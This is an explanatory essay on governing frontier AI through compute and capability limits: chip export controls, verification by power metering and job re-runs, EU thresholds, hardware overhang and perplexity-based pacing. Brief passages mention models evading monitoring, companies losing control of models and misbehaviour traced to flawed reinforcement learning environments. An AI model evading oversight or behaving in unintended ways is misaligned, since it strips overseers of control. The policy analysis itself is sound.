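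## Scarce compute as a brake and a means of control

A shortage of chips can also make AI development safer. It slows the improvement loop, as long as research depends on compute, and it gives governments something physical to count and restrict. Both effects weaken as compute becomes abundant. If a software-only intelligence explosion is possible, governments would have to control what laboratories do with the chips they already own, as well as limit the supply of new ones.

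### Why chips are easier to control than software

Large numbers of AI chips are hard to hide. A one-gigawatt data centre needs a substation and a lot of cooling equipment, and analysts already use satellite images to track construction. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) call computing power a "crucial, observable input to AI development".

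A government can also keep chips from someone, which is much harder to do with software. Anyone who obtains a training method or a finished model can copy it as often as they like, but a chip can be in only one place, and making another takes a factory.

Very few companies have the factories, so a government with influence over TSMC, ASML or one of the three main memory makers can affect supply worldwide. The United States has used this influence since 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Fist and colleagues want Congress to tighten both controls and intelligence agencies to find out where buyers are getting around them.

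Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for, so Fist and colleagues describe several ways to check. Power meters could help tell training from inference, because pretraining tends to draw more power and to produce large, synchronised peaks. But a developer might disguise one as the other, and reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference because much of it consists of running the model. Chips could also report securely on the code they run, or a trusted AI system could inspect a company's records and disclose only whether the company had broken the agreement.

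Another method is to re-run a small sample of a data centre's declared work. If inspectors repeat one job in a thousand and a forbidden training run consists of 5,000 jobs, they have a 99 percent chance of repeating at least one of those jobs. This works only if the company has declared all its chips.

None of these methods is ready, and by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Fist and colleagues expect that, until the methods improve, a reliable international agreement would require large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns.

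### Where the chips are

About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The United States can therefore regulate most of the world's AI chips without a treaty.

The rest is still a lot of compute. Ten percent of the 53 million H100-equivalents expected by the end of 2026 is about 5 million, enough for some 30 simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. An American limit could slow most frontier development, but it couldn't stop everyone else from training large models. Fist and colleagues warn that enforcing limits only at home might disadvantage American companies against Chinese ones. The location of chips is also an imperfect guide to who controls them, because a developer in one country can rent chips in another.

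The United States has most of the world's compute, which gives it a strong position in negotiations because it could offer to limit how that compute is used. Other countries may suspect that it would limit their compute and keep using its own. Export controls make an agreement harder to reach. They preserve the American lead for now, but they also give China a reason to build a separate chip industry, which would make supply less concentrated.

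### The European threshold

The European Union has far fewer chips to control, so it relies on controlling access to its market. Its AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Developers who offer such models in the EU must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, even if they trained the model elsewhere. A compute threshold is convenient because a developer knows before training starts whether the model will cross it.

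The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was high when GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was one of very few models above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models (10 to 80 across its scenarios) would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

The same projection gives a rough estimate of how many models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP now. It assumes that the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half. The number of models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2026 should therefore be close to the projected number above 10²⁶ in mid-2028, or slightly lower because developers release more models each year. That suggests 60 to 90 models. The true number may be smaller, since the projection doesn't account for the length of the pause in giant pretraining runs.

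A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is also no longer easy to detect. It would take about 3,200 H100s three months at 40 percent of peak speed. At Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, those H100s would need about 2 megawatts, far too little to stand out in a satellite image. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $14 million. If computation keeps getting cheaper at the current rate, the same run will cost about $260,000 in ten years.

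### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold even faster than cheaper chips do. If pretraining methods have become three times as efficient each year since the AI Act came into force in August 2024, a model just under the threshold at the end of 2026 can match one that would have needed about 13 times as much compute in August 2024.

Regulators who worry about a particular dangerous ability would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year to hold capability constant. It would reach 10²³ FLOP in late 2028, and in May 2025 Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed that level. Regulators who want to watch only the leading developers would have to raise the threshold instead, which would keep the number of regulated models manageable but leave increasingly capable ones unregulated.

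The problem may grow more slowly than this calculation implies. Gundlach and colleagues found that much algorithmic progress helps mainly at large scale, so runs held below a threshold would gain less from it. But training compute also doesn't reflect the gains from letting a finished model reason for longer. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several countries largely assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods.

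### Hardware overhang

Limiting training doesn't by itself stop companies from buying chips or improving their methods. Critics of pauses argue that a pause would create a hardware overhang, a stock of chips large enough that a developer could immediately use a new algorithm at great scale. They argue that the jump when the pause ended would be more dangerous than the gradual progress it replaced.

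Suppose governments impose a two-year ban on training runs above today's size. Each year, the supply of chips still grows 2.5-fold and algorithms still become three times as efficient. The table shows how much more effective compute a developer could use in its first run after the ban if its share of the chips stayed constant.

| What continues during the ban | Increase available at the end |
|---|---|
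| Chips and algorithms | 56-fold |
| Algorithms only | 9-fold |
| Chips only | 6-fold |
| Neither | None |

Without the ban, a system with 7.5 times today's effective compute would arrive after one year, and one with 56 times today's would arrive after two. With the ban, if the first big run takes six months, both could arrive after two and a half years. The ban delays the weaker system by 18 months and the stronger one by six. It also removes the year in which people could have studied the weaker system before the stronger one existed.

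In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They add that the jump may never happen, because governments could keep the limit or lift it gradually. In the example with chips only, if regulators doubled the permitted size of training runs every three months, the limit would catch up with the growing stock of chips after about a year.

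A pause is therefore more useful, and the critics' case weaker, if it also slows the build-up of chips and algorithms, if it ends in steps and nobody breaks it before then, and if safety researchers can learn a lot without newer models.

Chip purchases would probably slow during a long pause, since developers pay for them with revenue that partly depends on better models. They wouldn't stop, because existing models still have customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Amodei thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei's company sells such models, but the argument is sound, because today's agents do show the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers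 want to understand.

So overhang is mainly a reason to design a pause carefully. Unused algorithms may be a harder problem than unused chips. Larsen and colleagues point out that the algorithms can leak or be stolen, which would speed up other developers, whereas inspectors can at least see a warehouse full of chips.

### The pacing letter

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and colleagues read the letter as making three claims and assessed each one.

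They found some support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research. The length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in a similar amount of time. The evidence is weaker on research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. It was also unclear whether automation had sped up progress overall. In August, Anthropic's tests showed a faster trend, but Epoch AI's index didn't. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored above the trend on that index, though Bogaart and colleagues stress that this is a single data point.

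The letter also claims that automating AI research would pose serious risks. Fist and colleagues consider this plausible but hard to test. They worry most about attacks improving faster than defences, companies losing control of their models, and a widening gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases to the public.

They think whether pacing is a good response depends on how it is done. They propose that the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, develop thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications or improving safety. They don't think the current level of automation justifies this, but they want the government to prepare. They object to a proposed ban on new data centres because it would block useful applications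 along with risky research.

This plan could create a hardware overhang, because it also calls for more electricity and data centres in the United States. The stock of chips would keep growing while companies used fewer of them for research. Larsen and colleagues note that companies could later move the chips back and cause a sudden burst of progress. The government would need a way to keep the chips in their new use, or at least to notice quickly when a company moved them back.

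Amodei (2026) later went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks adds about 8 percent to a six-month development cycle. If automation cut the cycle to six weeks, the same wait would add a third, so a fixed delay slows a short cycle proportionally more than a long one.

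Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition encourages recklessness but doubts that the industry should regulate its own pace, especially when the company proposing the rules is ahead. A rule written by the leading company may protect its lead even if the company means well.

### Limits on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

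Altman and Brockman want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

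A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve. A perplexity limit avoids this problem because, under the scaling law, holding the loss fixed also holds effective compute fixed. If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, the developer has to cut physical compute to a third to stay within the limit.

However, pretraining is only part of the process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because they depend on the training data and how each model divides text into tokens.

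凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, welcomed the published data but raised three objections. One is that perplexity misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

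Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make the loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but it would give zero probability to tokens that occur in the test text, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice this, but subtler changes to the training objective or the tokens would be harder to judge, and some would have legitimate purposes.

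The third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

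*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, and companies might progress faster than that if reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were the only ways left to improve.

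Kaplan's objections show that a limit on perplexity can't be the only one. They are a weaker argument against having such a limit at all, since halving the pace of progress would still give safety researchers considerably more time. Larsen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, although they think further training alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

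### Why the proposals measure capability

Most of these proposals limit capability rather than compute, because compute has become a poor guide to what models can do. Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Tenobrus, who prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Capability is also more directly related to the danger, since a safeguard that works for one model may fail for a more capable one trained with the same number of FLOP.

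Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer capability limits to compute caps. Under a capability limit, they can keep buying chips and selling access to existing models, whereas a compute cap would restrict their whole business.

The drawback is that outsiders need the developer's cooperation to measure a model's capability, whereas an inspector can estimate a data centre's computing power from its electricity supply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Amodei's plan tries to address this by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

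Some proposals restrict compute only for certain uses. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, but not the compute they spend on safety work or serving customers. Because companies would have an incentive to relabel capabilities research as safety work, Westover and Sheffield prefer a broad definition of capabilities research, even though it sometimes includes harmless work.

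A combined system could use capability tests to decide when a limit applies and chip records to check whether companies obey it. This would work best for the largest training runs. At Colossus 2's ratio, a run the size of Grok 4's needs about 100 megawatts for three months. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year and chips 40 percent more efficient, training an equally capable model four years later will need about a third of a megawatt. Inspectors could probably still find the biggest runs then, but they would be unlikely to find everyone able to train a model as capable as Grok 4.
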